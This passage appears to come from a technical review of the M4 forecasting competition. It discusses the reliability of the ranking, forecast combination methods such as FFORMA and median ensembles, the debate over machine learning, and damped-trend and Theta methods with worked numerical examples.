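The six entries that used only machine learning finished 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th, in a ranking that also includes the organisers' own methods. Only the highest-ranked of them beat Naive2.

### How firm the ranking is

The winner led second place by 0.017, more than three times the 0.005 gap between second and fifth. The tenth-placed method scored 0.869, still well ahead of Comb.

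*Foundation or Formula?* tests whether such gaps could be luck. It ranks 22 methods by MASE on each of 1,000 long monthly series and compares their average ranks. FFORMA had the best average, 9.85, and methods within 1.04 of that did not differ significantly from it. All of M4's top six were within this margin, including the winner at 10.72, but the entries placed seventh to tenth were not. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of series, so on all 48,000 monthly series it would be about 0.15, and the same differences in rank would be statistically significant. That calculation assumes the series are independent, which Löning and Király warn is implausible for M4, so the true margin is wider.

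With 100,000 series, chance is a weak explanation for the winner's lead, but the order from second to fifth is much less certain. In the sample of 1,000 series, the leading entries' OWA differed from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03, six times the gap between second and fifth place. The ranking also depends on the mix of frequencies. When Mallona (2026) weights the six frequencies equally in *M4 forecasting competition*, Pawlikowski and colleagues come first, FFORMA second and Smyl third. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) finds that on the monthly series even the best methods rarely achieve gains that no other method comes close to matching.

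Legaki and Koutsouri's eighth place shows how much a method's overall rank depends on the mix of data frequencies. Their entry applied the Theta method after a transformation that evens out the size of a series' fluctuations. It scored 0.917 on the 1,000 monthly series, slightly worse than Comb's 0.911, so its high rank must come from other frequencies. The most likely source is the yearly data, which carry 38 per cent of the weight in the OWA.

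Twelve of the top seventeen methods were combinations, which suggests that combining helped but is weak evidence that it caused their success. Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, count fifteen combinations in the top 25, so combinations held only three of the next eight places. More careful forecasters may also be more likely to combine methods. A fairer test would compare a combination with the methods it combines, on the same series.

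### FFORMA: weights learned from other series

FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) uses a large collection of time series to learn which methods suit which kinds of series.

1. Cut the last few values off each training series, as many as the forecast horizon.
2. Describe what remains by 42 numbers, called features, such as the strength of the trend, the strength of the seasonal pattern and the correlation between neighbouring values.
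3. Forecast the missing stretch with every method in a fixed pool and record the errors. The pool includes ETS, ARIMA, Theta, naive forecasts and one small neural network.
4. Train boosted trees to turn the features into one score for each method. A tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects mistakes that the earlier ones left.
5. Convert the scores to weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The training adjusts the trees to make the average loss of the weighted combination as small as possible.
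6. To make the real forecast, compute the features of the complete series, obtain the weights and average the methods' forecasts.

Suppose the pool had two methods, with scores of 1 and 0. Their weights would be 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 and 0.27. If they forecast 100 and 110, the combination would forecast 102.7.

FFORMA fits its statistical methods locally, to one series at a time, but learns how to weight them globally, using the same trees for the whole collection. This helps with a series of thirteen observations, which has almost no data to spare for testing methods against each other. FFORMA can give it the weights that worked on thousands of series with similar features.

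*Peeking inside FFORMS* (Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2019) describes a related method that uses features to pick one model per series rather than averaging several. Hyndman, who worked on both methods, told an audience in January 2019 that the averaging version was slower but substantially more accurate. The two methods also use different kinds of trees, so averaging may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

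### A weighted ensemble based on recent errors

Pawlikowski and Chorowska weighted the models in their combination separately for each series. They first sorted the series into 13 classes by frequency and, for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, by whether statistical tests found a trend or a seasonal pattern. For each class, they started with a long list of models and tried removing them one at a time, beginning with the least accurate. If removing a model raised the combination's error on held-back data, they put it back.

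They then tested the surviving models on each series using rolling-origin evaluation, which moves the forecast date through the last few observations. For a quarterly series, they fitted each model to all but the last eight values and forecast the next one, then to all but the last seven, and so on, which gave eight one-step errors per model. For most frequencies, a model's weight was 1/s², where s was the average sMAPE of its forecasts, so a model with half the error got four times the weight.

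Their worked example is a quarterly series that rose from 1,281 in early 2005 to 1,757 in the third quarter of 2014. Theta's average one-step error was 0.73 per cent, which gave it 15.5 per cent of the total weight. For each of the eight models, the table shows the forecast for the last of the eight quarters and the error over all eight quarters.

| Model | Weight | Forecast for quarter 8 | sMAPE |
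|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, automatic choice | 20.5% | 1,951 | 2.71 |
| ARIMA | 20.2% | 1,874 | 0.65 |
| ETS, damped trend allowed | 18.6% | 1,893 | 1.34 |
| Theta | 15.5% | 1,799 | 2.03 |
| Optimised Theta | 15.2% | 1,798 | 2.06 |
| ETS without trend | 8.1% | 1,757 | 3.49 |
| Straight line | 1.8% | 1,788 | 3.61 |
| Mean of the series | 0.05% | 1,506 | 18.61 |
| Weighted combination | | 1,859 | 0.18 |
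| Actual value | | 1,868 | |

The automatic ETS model, which had the largest weight, extended the trend too steeply and ended 83 too high, while Theta ended 69 too low. Their errors largely cancelled, and the combination had less than a third of the error of the best single model. This one illustrative series shows where the gain comes from, but not how large it is on average. It also shows that good one-step forecasts are an imperfect guide to accuracy two years ahead.

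Pawlikowski and Chorowska found that averaging every model on the list was never the best choice, and neither was averaging only a few top performers. Adding a forecast that simply repeats the last observed value often helped, even where it was the worst model on its own.

On daily data, their entry used a weighted combination for only 6 per cent of the series. For 61 per cent, it used the last value as the forecast. For the other 33 per cent, it searched all the daily series for the stretch most similar to the recent past, then rescaled and copied what had followed. It also copied continuations for 40 per cent of the hourly series. This probably helps explain why the entry comes first when Mallona counts the daily and hourly data as heavily as the monthly data.

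### The median of four models

Petropoulos and Svetunkov ran four automatic methods on each series and combined the forecasts without estimating weights. At each horizon, they took the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. If the forecasts are 96, 104, 106 and 130, the median is 105, while the mean is 109 because the outlier pulls it up.

The four methods were ETS, ARIMA, complex exponential smoothing (CES) and the dynamic optimised Theta model (DOTM). CES can move gradually between a level and a trend, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the series has a trend. DOTM is a version of Theta that tunes, for each series, how strongly the forecast responds to short-term movements. The next table gives the percentage by which each method's sMAPE exceeded that of the median.

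| Data | ETS | CES | ARIMA | DOTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12.3 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Quarterly | 5.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Monthly | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| All series | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

This comparison is better evidence for combining than the ranking is, because the series, software and forecasters are the same. Overall, the median beat each of the models it combined, on both sMAPE and MASE. The exception was the yearly data, where DOTM alone did as well as the median, so adding the three weaker models neither helped nor hurt.

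Using the median instead of the mean made little difference overall. The mean's sMAPE was 0.3 per cent higher and its MASE was the same. On hourly data the gap was 16 per cent, because CES had an sMAPE more than double the median's, and the median is less affected than the mean when one model fails.

Several of the methods in these three combinations are state-space models. ETS, CES and DOTM all have state-space forms with a single source of error, as does any ARIMA model. None of the combinations includes a structural model, so their success supports state-space forecasting in general but does not directly test structural models.

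### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose three forecasts have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is 0.8. The variance of the average error is the sum of three variances and six covariances, divided by nine:

- (3σ² + 6 × 0.8σ²) / 9 = 0.87σ²

If n forecasts each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance to 0.67σ² when the correlation is 0.5, but only to 0.97σ² when it is 0.95. Adding more forecasts never brings the variance below ρσ².

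That floor exists because all the forecasts share the part of the error caused by future disturbances, such as a strike or a cold winter, that no method could have extrapolated from the series' past. The rest of the error comes from each method's own mistakes, such as a poorly estimated slope. If the shared part makes up 80 per cent of the error variance and the mistakes are independent, the correlation between the errors is 0.8. Averaging three forecasts then reduces the part due to mistakes from 20 per cent of the original variance to under 7 per cent, but doesn't change the shared 80 per cent.

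Agathangelou and colleagues plotted the errors of the top ten entries on the series that were hardest to forecast. On most of the yearly, quarterly, monthly and daily series in this group, the ten entries had almost identical errors, so combining them would barely have helped.

A variance ratio of 0.87 means that errors are typically about 7 per cent smaller, since the square root of 0.87 is 0.93. The gains in M4 were similar. The individual methods that Petropoulos and Svetunkov combined had errors 3 to 10 per cent larger than the median of their forecasts did. In Löning and Király's rerun of the benchmarks, simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing had MASEs of 1.885, 1.830 and 1.718, which average 1.811. Comb, which averages the three methods' forecasts, scored 1.687, about 7 per cent below that average.

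Comb's error could not have exceeded 1.811, the average of its three members' errors. By the triangle inequality, the absolute error of an averaged forecast is at most the average of the individual absolute errors. It equals that average when all the forecasts miss on the same side of the outcome and is smaller when they fall on both sides. This holds for any series, whatever the variances or correlations of the errors. It doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best member, though. Comb beat damped smoothing, the best of the three, by only 2 per cent, so a forecaster who had known in advance which member was best would have lost little by using it alone.

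Adding a weak forecast to a combination can make it less accurate. If two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an equal average beats the better forecast only if the weaker one's typical error is no more than about 11 per cent larger. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 30 per cent. A poor model that makes unusual mistakes can therefore help a combination more than a good model whose mistakes are similar to the others', which fits what Pawlikowski and Chorowska saw with the last-value forecast.

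In theory, weights based on the true variances and correlations of the forecast errors are at least as good as equal weights. In practice the forecaster has to estimate them, often from only a few past errors, and the estimation error can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. FFORMA partly avoids it by estimating its weights from a large collection of series. Its OWA was about 1 per cent lower than that of Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median, a small improvement for a more complex method, and the two combined different pools of models.

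### Uncertainty about the model itself

Forecasts can go wrong for several reasons even when the future resembles the past. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) separates uncertainty about a model's parameters, such as the slope of a trend, from uncertainty about its structure, such as whether the trend is linear or quadratic. Automatic software usually chooses the structure with an information criterion, which scores a model on its fit, with a penalty for each parameter. The software then forecasts as though the chosen model were certainly correct.

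On a short series, the data can barely favor one model over another. In an invented example, a structural model with a flat level fits a yearly series almost as well as one with a slope, and scores one point better on the Akaike criterion. The standard conversion gives weights of 0.62 for the flat model and 0.38 for the sloping one. Six years ahead, the flat model forecasts 100 and the sloping model 118. Selecting the better-scoring model gives 100, and the weighted average gives 106.8. If a small revision to the data then puts the sloping model one point ahead, the selected forecast jumps to 118, while the average rises only to 111.2.

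*Foundation or Formula?* provides a rough check with real data. It forecasts the same 1,000 monthly series while restricting how much of their history each method can use. These are the MASEs, all on the same scale:

| Observations used | Average of the three | ETS | ARIMA | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 | 1.096 | 1.129 | 1.175 | 1.150 |
| Last 48 | 0.955 | 0.996 | 1.019 | 1.011 |
| Last 96 | 0.947 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 1.003 |
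| All | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.939 | 1.006 |

The average does best in every row, although the best single method changes from ETS to ARIMA as the history grows. The average beats the best single method by 3 to 4 per cent with up to 96 observations and by about 1 per cent with the full history, typically 281 months. This fits the idea that averaging protects against a poor choice of model, since a longer history makes the choice easier.

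Averaging forecasts does not help when all the models make the same mistake. In simulations with only two years of monthly data, *Foundation or Formula?* finds that automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA both selected models without a seasonal pattern and forecast very badly. An average of the two would also miss the seasonal pattern.

Relying on one structural specification is risky because a local linear trend, a fixed drift and a damped trend can all fit a short history well yet produce quite different forecasts. Software can choose among them, but the data may support the choice only weakly. The M4 results favour averaging forecasts from several specifications, preferably including a model from another family, unless the series is long or the forecaster has outside knowledge of how it behaves. A prediction interval from a single specification also leaves out the uncertainty about which structure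 is right.

Choosing a method carefully for each series can still work well. Nikolopoulos and colleagues point out that Forecast Pro, which does this, beat all the benchmarks in M4. Combining also takes more computing time. They report that Theta needed 12.7 minutes for all 100,000 series on an eight-core machine, against 888 minutes for ETS and 3,030 for ARIMA. Such differences could decide which method a retailer uses if it has only a few hours each night to forecast 150,000 products. They also ask whether the credit for a successful combination belongs to the person who averages the forecasts or to the people who developed the methods.

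### Averaging components across time scales

An average of ETS and ARIMA forecasts has no slope or seasonal pattern of its own, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the components. In *Improving forecasting by estimating time series structural components across multiple frequencies* (2014), Nikolaos Kourentzes, Fotios Petropoulos and Juan Trapero average the components instead. Their method, the multiple aggregation prediction algorithm or MAPA, works like this for a monthly series:

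1. Average the data over blocks of two months, three months and so on up to twelve, which gives twelve versions of the series including the original.
2. Let the software choose and fit an exponential smoothing model to each version separately.
3. Extract the level, trend and seasonal pattern from each model, and convert them to the monthly scale and to additive form.
4. Average all the levels, then all the trends. Average the seasonal patterns only from versions whose blocks divide evenly into the year and still show one.
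5. Add the averaged components to obtain the forecast.

Suppose, to simplify, that there are three versions. The monthly model has no trend, the quarterly model has a slope of 1.5 per quarter and the yearly model has a slope of 9.6 per year. These slopes equal 0, 0.5 and 0.8 per month, so the combined slope is their average, 0.43 per month. Because a version where the software finds no trend counts as zero, the method shrinks trends that appear only at some time scales, without anyone having to set a shrinkage factor.

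Averaging over longer blocks smooths out noise and the seasonal pattern, which makes slow movements easier to see. It also leaves few observations. Three years of monthly data become three yearly averages, which are hardly enough to fit a model. Every version comes from the same data, so aggregation adds no information. Petropoulos and Svetunkov attribute its benefits mainly to lower uncertainty about the model. The software chooses a model twelve times, each time for a different version of the series, so one bad choice affects only a twelfth of the level and the trend.

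They expected their four-model median to be even more accurate if applied at several time scales, but did not test this in their entry. Nikolopoulos and colleagues suggest MAPA as a demanding benchmark for new methods. The approach is appealing for structural models because it keeps a level, a slope and a seasonal pattern that people can inspect, although the averaged components no longer belong to any single fitted model.

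### The dispute over machine learning

The organisers listed the poor performance of the six pure machine-learning entries among the five main findings of their 2018 paper. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reports that the organisers had predicted before the results that complex machine-learning methods would be no more accurate than simple ones. The six entries fit this prediction, but the top two did not, since Smyl used a neural network and FFORMA used boosted trees. SAS counts eight competitors who used machine learning in some form, so two of them took the first two places and the other six finished behind Comb.

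Januschowski and colleagues at Amazon object to dividing methods into "statistical" and "machine learning". In their view, "statistical" had come to mean variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" meant either neural networks and random forests or everything else. They call the distinction tribal. It also doesn't match the mathematics, since damped-trend smoothing is non-linear and some machine-learning methods are linear. They prefer to compare global with local methods, or single models with ensembles. They say neural networks had given mixed results as local methods and improved when forecasters used them as global ones.

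The organisers' finding accurately describes the entries. Five of the six were less accurate than Naive2, however they are classified. A practitioner who fitted a standard neural network to each series in 2018 would probably have been disappointed. The rerun by Löning and Király partly supports this. Its two neural benchmarks had errors 5 to 62 per cent below the originals' but were still less accurate than Naive2 overall.

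The finding does not extend to machine learning in general. In the same rerun, simple machine-learning methods trained on one series at a time beat the statistical methods on the hourly data and came close to the best M4 entries. Every hourly series has at least 700 observations, while most M4 series are far shorter. The finding also rests on six entries, which are too few to judge the field by and were not chosen to represent it. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six business forecasting contests on the Kaggle platform and found that global ensembles tended to beat local single models. However, those contests also supplied information that M4 withheld, such as outside variables and the links between series.

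## How far ahead should an estimated trend be extended?

Averaging several models often shrinks the trend, because some of the models have no trend. Comb, for example, includes simple exponential smoothing, whose forecasts are flat. Forecasters can also shrink a trend on purpose. Holt's method adds the full slope for every period of the horizon, so an error in the slope shifts the forecast six times as far after six periods as after one. Other methods add a shrinking part of the slope each period, a fixed fraction of it, or none of it.

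### The damped trend

Gardner and Eddie McKenzie introduced the damped trend in *Forecasting trends in time series* (1985). The first M competition had shown that extending a straight line indefinitely was often too optimistic, or too pessimistic for a falling series. They added one parameter to Holt's method, a damping factor φ between 0 and 1:

- level: ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)
- slope: bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)φbₜ₋₁
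- forecast h periods ahead: ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

Setting φ to 1 gives Holt's method, and setting it to 0 gives a flat forecast. In between, each step ahead adds φ times as much growth as the step before. Here are the forecasts for a series with a level of 100 and a slope of 10:

| Steps ahead | Full slope | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Half the slope | No slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 105 | 100 |
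| 3 | 130 | 124.4 | 115 | 100 |
| 6 | 160 | 142.2 | 130 | 100 |
| 18 | 280 | 176.5 | 190 | 100 |

The damped forecast starts close to the full trend and falls below the half-slope forecast from the fourteenth step. It never passes 190, because the powers of φ add up to at most φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 here. The forecast is sensitive to φ. With φ = 0.8, the six-step forecast is 129.5, almost the same as the half-slope forecast, and the ceiling is 140.

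Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series of the first M competition. It was more accurate than smoothing with a straight-line trend, particularly at long horizons.

### Trends in the M4 results

M4's Holt and damped benchmarks differ only in the damping parameter φ, so comparing them isolates the effect of damping. The overall scores below come from the organisers. The yearly scores come from Sbrana and Silvestrini (2024, *The R codes*), who reran the benchmarks on all 23,000 yearly series.

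| Method | Growth in the forecast | sMAPE, all series | sMAPE, yearly | MASE, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | None | 13.09 | 16.40 | 3.98 |
| Holt | Full slope | 13.77 | 16.54 | 3.58 |
| Damped trend | Shrinking slope | 12.66 | 15.16 | 3.37 |

Damping the trend in Holt's method reduced the overall sMAPE by 8 per cent and the OWA from 0.971 to 0.907. Without damping, Holt's sMAPE was worse than that of simple exponential smoothing and slightly worse than Naive2's 13.56.

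The estimated slope still carries information about the next six years of the yearly series. On those series, simple smoothing had the same MASE as repeating the last value, while Holt's method was 10 per cent lower and the damped trend 15 per cent lower. Holt's method hardly differs from simple smoothing on yearly sMAPE, probably because MASE gives more weight to long, growing series, where a flat forecast misses most. Overall, Holt's method has a worse sMAPE than simple smoothing, and nearly all of the difference comes from the quarterly, monthly and other more frequent data. A monthly forecast extends the slope for up to eighteen steps, so an error in the slope accumulates for longer.

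The local linear trend model has the same weakness as Holt's method. Its slope follows a random walk, so the best forecast of every future slope is the latest estimate, and the forecast continues at that slope indefinitely. Replacing the random walk with bₜ₊₁ = φbₜ + ζₜ, where 0 < φ < 1, damps the trend in this structural model too.

### The Theta method halves the slope

Vassilios Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos published the Theta method in 2000, and described it in a very different way. They split a series, after removing any seasonal pattern, into "theta lines" that exaggerate or flatten its bends. If A + Bt is the straight line fitted to the data by regression, the theta line for a coefficient θ is

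- Zₜ(θ) = θyₜ + (1 − θ)(A + Bt)

With θ = 0, the data drop out and only the regression line is left. With θ = 2, every departure from that line doubles. The standard method extends the θ = 0 line as it stands, forecasts the θ = 2 line with simple smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. Here it is on five invented observations, with a smoothing weight of 0.5:

| Period | Data | θ = 0 line | θ = 2 line | θ = 2 line, smoothed |
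|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 104 | 103 | 105 | 103 |
| 3 | 105 | 107 | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | 108 | 111 | 105 | 104 |
| 5 | 118 | 115 | 121 | 112.5 |

The regression line reaches 119 in period 6 and 123 in period 7, while the smoothed line stays at 112.5. Averaging the two lines gives forecasts of 115.75 and 117.75. The forecast therefore rises by 2 per period, half the regression slope of 4, because the smoothed line is flat.

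Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, complained that the original description took several pages of algebra and was hard to follow. They proved that the forecasts are those of simple exponential smoothing with a drift. The argument is short. Call the smoothed θ = 2 line mₜ, and define a level halfway between it and the regression line:

- ℓₜ = ½(mₜ + A + Bt)

Simple smoothing gives mₜ = α(2yₜ − A − Bt) + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the definition of ℓₜ and collecting terms leaves

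- ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + ½B)

This is the level equation of Holt's method with the slope fixed at ½B, and the forecast h periods ahead is ℓₜ + ½Bh. In the example, the level ends at 113.75, and adding 2 gives 115.75 again. Fiorucci and colleagues show that the two versions match exactly if they start from corresponding levels.

The same algebra works for other values of θ, provided the two forecasts get weights that reproduce the original data. The drift is then (1 − 1/θ)B, which is zero when θ = 1, three quarters of the slope when θ = 4, and close to the full slope when θ is very large. Accordingly, *The Theta Model*, in the statsmodels documentation, says that θ affects only how much the trend is damped. The method that won M3 therefore shrinks the trend by half, a fraction set by convention rather than estimated from the data.

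A later version of the Theta method, the optimised Theta model of Fiorucci and colleagues, estimates θ together with the smoothing weight for each series. Their dynamic version, DOTM, also refits the regression line at every period, using the data up to then. When it forecasts several steps ahead, it treats its earlier forecasts as new data, so the slope can change over the forecast period. In *Generalizing the Theta method for automatic forecasting*, Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Makridakis (2020) allow exponential trends as well as straight ones, let the slope vary, and add a multiplicative form. They report better forecasts than classic Theta's on the M, M3 and M4 data.

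### THIMA and Card

Castle and colleagues built a stripped-down Theta to find out why the original works. They call it THIMA, for trend-halved integrated moving average, and it has three steps:

1. Take the changes from one period to the next and subtract half their average, ½τ, from each.
2. Fit the model εₜ + θεₜ₋₁ to what remains, where each ε is a new shock. (This θ is an ordinary moving-average coefficient and has nothing to do with theta lines.)
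3. Forecast h periods ahead with yₜ + ½τh + θεₜ, using the last observation and the last estimated shock.

The final term corrects the starting point, so if the last observation was unusually high and θ is negative, the forecast starts below it. For the five observations above, the average change is 4.5, so the forecast rises by 2.25 per period. With θ = −0.5, which corresponds to a smoothing weight of 0.5, THIMA forecasts 116.2 for period 6, close to Theta's 115.75.

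The recommended version, THIMA.log, uses logarithms unless a simple variance test clearly favours the original units. Only about 3 per cent of the yearly M4 series stay in those units. For the rest, the method halves the average growth rate instead of the average increase, which makes a large difference for long series. Suppose a series starts at 100 and grows by 5 per cent a year for 27 years. It reaches 373, and at the same growth rate it will rise by 18.7 the next year. The average past rise is 10.1, and half of that is only 27 per cent of the next rise. Halving the growth rate gives a forecast rise of 9.2, which is about half of the next rise.

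Castle and colleagues also ran the yearly series backwards, so that growth became decline. Theta's sMAPE was then 19 per cent higher than that of a last-value forecast, whereas THIMA.log's was 19 per cent lower. On M3's yearly series, most of THIMA.log's gain over Theta seems to come from the logarithms. The sMAPE was 16.72 for plain Theta, 16.00 for Theta with THIMA.log's rule for logarithms, and 16.10 for THIMA.log.

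Their actual M4 entry, Card, averages the forecasts of two models, Delta and Rho, that both restrain growth. Delta dampens the sample's average growth rate, and Rho is an adaptive autoregressive model, which forecasts a series from its own previous value (Climate Econometrics, *Card forecasts for M4*, 2019). Delta also discards the largest changes before averaging, so that one extraordinary year does not set the trend.

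A calibration step then treats the averaged forecasts as if they were observations, fits a richer autoregressive model to the extended series, and uses that model's fitted values as the final forecasts. This changes little on yearly data but helps on seasonal data.

Card's OWA of 0.865 placed it ninth. Its yearly forecasts disappointed the team, who had considered including a Theta-like forecast before the deadline but decided against it, which they call a mistake. Their revised method, Cardt, adds THIMA.log to the average for yearly, quarterly and monthly data. The yearly scores below for the Theta family come from Sbrana and Silvestrini, and the rest come from Castle and colleagues.

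| Method | Treatment of growth | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Half the regression slope | 14.60 | 3.38 |
| AutoTheta | Fitted fraction of a straight or exponential trend | 13.80 | 3.18 |
| DOTM | Fitted fraction, with the line refitted each period | 13.68 | 3.08 |
| THIMA.log | Half the average growth rate, usually | 13.55 | 3.05 |
| Card, as submitted | Average of two damped models | 13.91 | 3.26 |
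| Cardt | Card's two models and THIMA.log | 13.50 | 3.09 |

AutoTheta implements the same three extensions that Spiliotis and colleagues describe. Sbrana and Silvestrini's structural version of Theta also scored in this range.

THIMA.log has only one estimated coefficient besides the average growth rate, yet it matched or beat every other method in the table except Cardt, which includes it. Castle and colleagues designed both methods after the competition, when the outcomes were available, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable with those of actual entries. Cardt's OWA of 0.849 would have put it just behind the sixth-placed entry.

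The benefit of using a halved trend rather than no trend increases with the horizon. Castle and colleagues withheld the last few values of the yearly training series and compared each method's sMAPE with that of a last-value forecast. The sMAPE of THIMA.log, which halves the trend, was 4 per cent lower with one value withheld, 15 per cent lower with three and 25 per cent lower with six.

### Why does damping help?

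Part of the answer is that the slope is an estimate. Let b be the true slope and s the standard error of its estimate, and suppose the forecaster extends only a fraction k of the estimated slope. The expected squared error that this adds to the forecast h periods ahead is

- h² × ((1 − k)²b² + k²s²)

The first term is the error from leaving out real growth, and the second is the error from extending a misestimated slope. Their sum is smallest when k = b²/(b² + s²), so halving is ideal when the standard error is as large as the slope.

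In a yearly series of 28 observations, with average growth of 3 per cent and random variation of 6 percentage points around it, the standard error of the average growth rate is about 1.2 points. The best fraction of the estimated trend to use in the forecast is then 0.87. With only 13 observations, it is 0.75. Estimation error alone would not justify halving the trend in either case. Holt's slope can be much less reliable because it gives most weight to recent changes. If it effectively reflects the last five changes, the best fraction falls to 0.56.

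The best fraction k is the same at every horizon h, because real growth and estimation error both increase in proportion to h. Uncertainty about a constant slope is therefore a reason to use a fixed fraction, as Theta does. Reducing the slope further at each step needs a different justification, which is that the trend may change during the forecast period.

Castle and colleagues emphasise structural breaks, such as financial crises, wars and changes of policy, after which a series no longer behaves as it did. If a series grows by 10 a year for ten years and then by 2 a year for five, its average yearly rise is 7.3, and half of that is much closer to the current rate. But if growth had sped up from 2 to 10 over the same periods, the average would be 4.7, and halving it would make the forecast worse. Breaks favour damping only if trends weaken more often than they strengthen, or if new slopes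 tend to be closer to zero than the old ones.

The M4 sample may have exaggerated this advantage. Almost half of the yearly training series ended in 2008 or 2009, so their forecasts covered the years after the financial crisis, when many economies grew more slowly. The slowdown cannot fully explain the advantage, though, because damping also improved accuracy on data from the first M competition and Theta won M3, and both competitions took place long before the crisis.

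McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, turned the idea of changing trends into a model. They were dissatisfied that, after twenty years of good results, nobody had a convincing account of when damping is the best thing to do. In their random-coefficient model, the slope equation is

- bₜ = Aₜbₜ₋₁ + a random shock

where Aₜ is 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise. In each period the current trend continues with probability φ, or ends and gives way to a new slope that is zero on average. The trend is still running i periods from now with probability φⁱ. Expected growth over h periods is therefore φ + φ² + … + φʰ times the current slope, which is exactly the damped forecast.

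φ can therefore be read as the persistence of the trend. A run of the trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, or nine periods when φ = 0.9. McKenzie and Gardner now argue that trends that end at random are the more realistic description, and that a straight line approximates them well over short horizons. They had previously regarded the straight line as a reasonable description that must break down eventually, and damping as a correction for long horizons.

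The model also implies much wider prediction intervals. In the example with a level of 100 and a slope of 10, there is a 53 per cent chance that the trend lasts all six periods and takes the series to 160, and a 10 per cent chance that it ends immediately and leaves the series at 100. The damped forecast of 142 is the average over all possible end dates. If growth is zero once the trend ends, uncertainty about the end date alone gives the outcome a standard deviation of about 22. The standard damped model, in which the slope shrinks by a fixed factor, omits this uncertainty. McKenzie and Gardner suggest that the omission may partly explain why published intervals are so often too narrow.

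The weak point is the assumption that a new slope averages zero. In a growing economy, when one trend ends, the next is likely to be upward too, so it would make more sense to shrink the slope towards the typical growth rate of similar series than towards zero. A single series contains little information about that rate, but a global method could estimate it from many series.

An experiment by Castle and colleagues helps distinguish between estimation error and changes in trend. For each yearly series, they generated an artificial one whose growth rates had the same average and variance but were drawn independently, so the underlying rate never changed. The table gives each method's sMAPE over six years, divided by that of the last-value forecast.

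| Data | THIMA.log | Delta | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yearly series | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Artificial series with constant average growth | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Estimation error is similar in the two rows. Halving the growth rate increases errors little or not at all on the real series, but on the artificial ones it makes them about an eighth larger than those of Delta and Rho. This suggests that real growth is less persistent than a constant rate, as both the structural-break argument and the random-coefficient model assume. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the artificial series also lack any tendency for a rise to be followed by a fall, and THIMA's moving-average term can capture such a tendency.

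### When growth is steady

If a series grows at a strong and stable rate, damping leaves out growth that will almost certainly happen. Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 series, each with 28 yearly observations and six more to forecast, using a process that resembles the yearly M4 data. Each series has a constant underlying growth rate, random variation around it and an occasional large shock. They varied the typical growth rate and the amount of noise. The best fractions in the table come from applying the formula for k to a series with the stated growth and noise, ignoring the large shocks. The last three columns are sMAPEs.

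| Growth | Noise | Best fraction | Theta | THIMA.log | Cardt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.43 | 13.55 | 13.01 | 12.96 |
| 3% | 9% | 0.75 | 20.69 | 18.66 | 18.51 |
| 3% | 6% | 0.87 | 16.56 | 14.40 | 13.87 |
| 5% | 6% | 0.95 | 22.37 | 16.60 | 14.69 |
| 3% | 3% | 0.96 | 13.22 | 10.64 | 9.15 |

When growth is weak and noisy, the best fraction of the trend to extend is close to a half, and THIMA.log does as well as Cardt. As growth becomes faster or steadier, Cardt's lead increases to 12 and then 14 per cent. Cardt also damps growth, but less rigidly, so the simulation shows the loss of accuracy from always halving the trend, not from damping in general. The simulation includes no method that extends the trend in full.

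Running totals are a more extreme case. When Castle and colleagues replaced each yearly M4 series with its cumulative sum, THIMA.log's sMAPE was 53 per cent of the last-value forecast's, and Cardt's was 23 per cent. THIMA.log's result is about what one would expect, since a method that forecasts half the growth misses by half as much as a flat forecast. A default that halves the trend is therefore risky for forecasting cumulative sales or total cases in an epidemic.

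In principle, estimating φ solves this problem, because a steady trend should produce a φ close to 1 and forecasts almost identical to Holt's. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, checked how often that happens by fitting the damped trend method to the 3,003 M3 series. Depending on its parameters, the method can reduce to any of at least ten simpler ones, from a random walk to a fixed straight line. The fitted version included some damping for 84 per cent of the series when the starting level and slope came from the first five observations, and for 70 per cent when they came from the whole series. It was simple smoothing, with no trend, for less than 1 per cent.

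These percentages overstate how many series still had a damped trend when the forecasts began. For about a quarter of the series, the best fit was simple smoothing with a drift that fades from the start of the data. With φ = 0.9, only 12 per cent of the drift remains after twenty periods, so the forecast is nearly flat.

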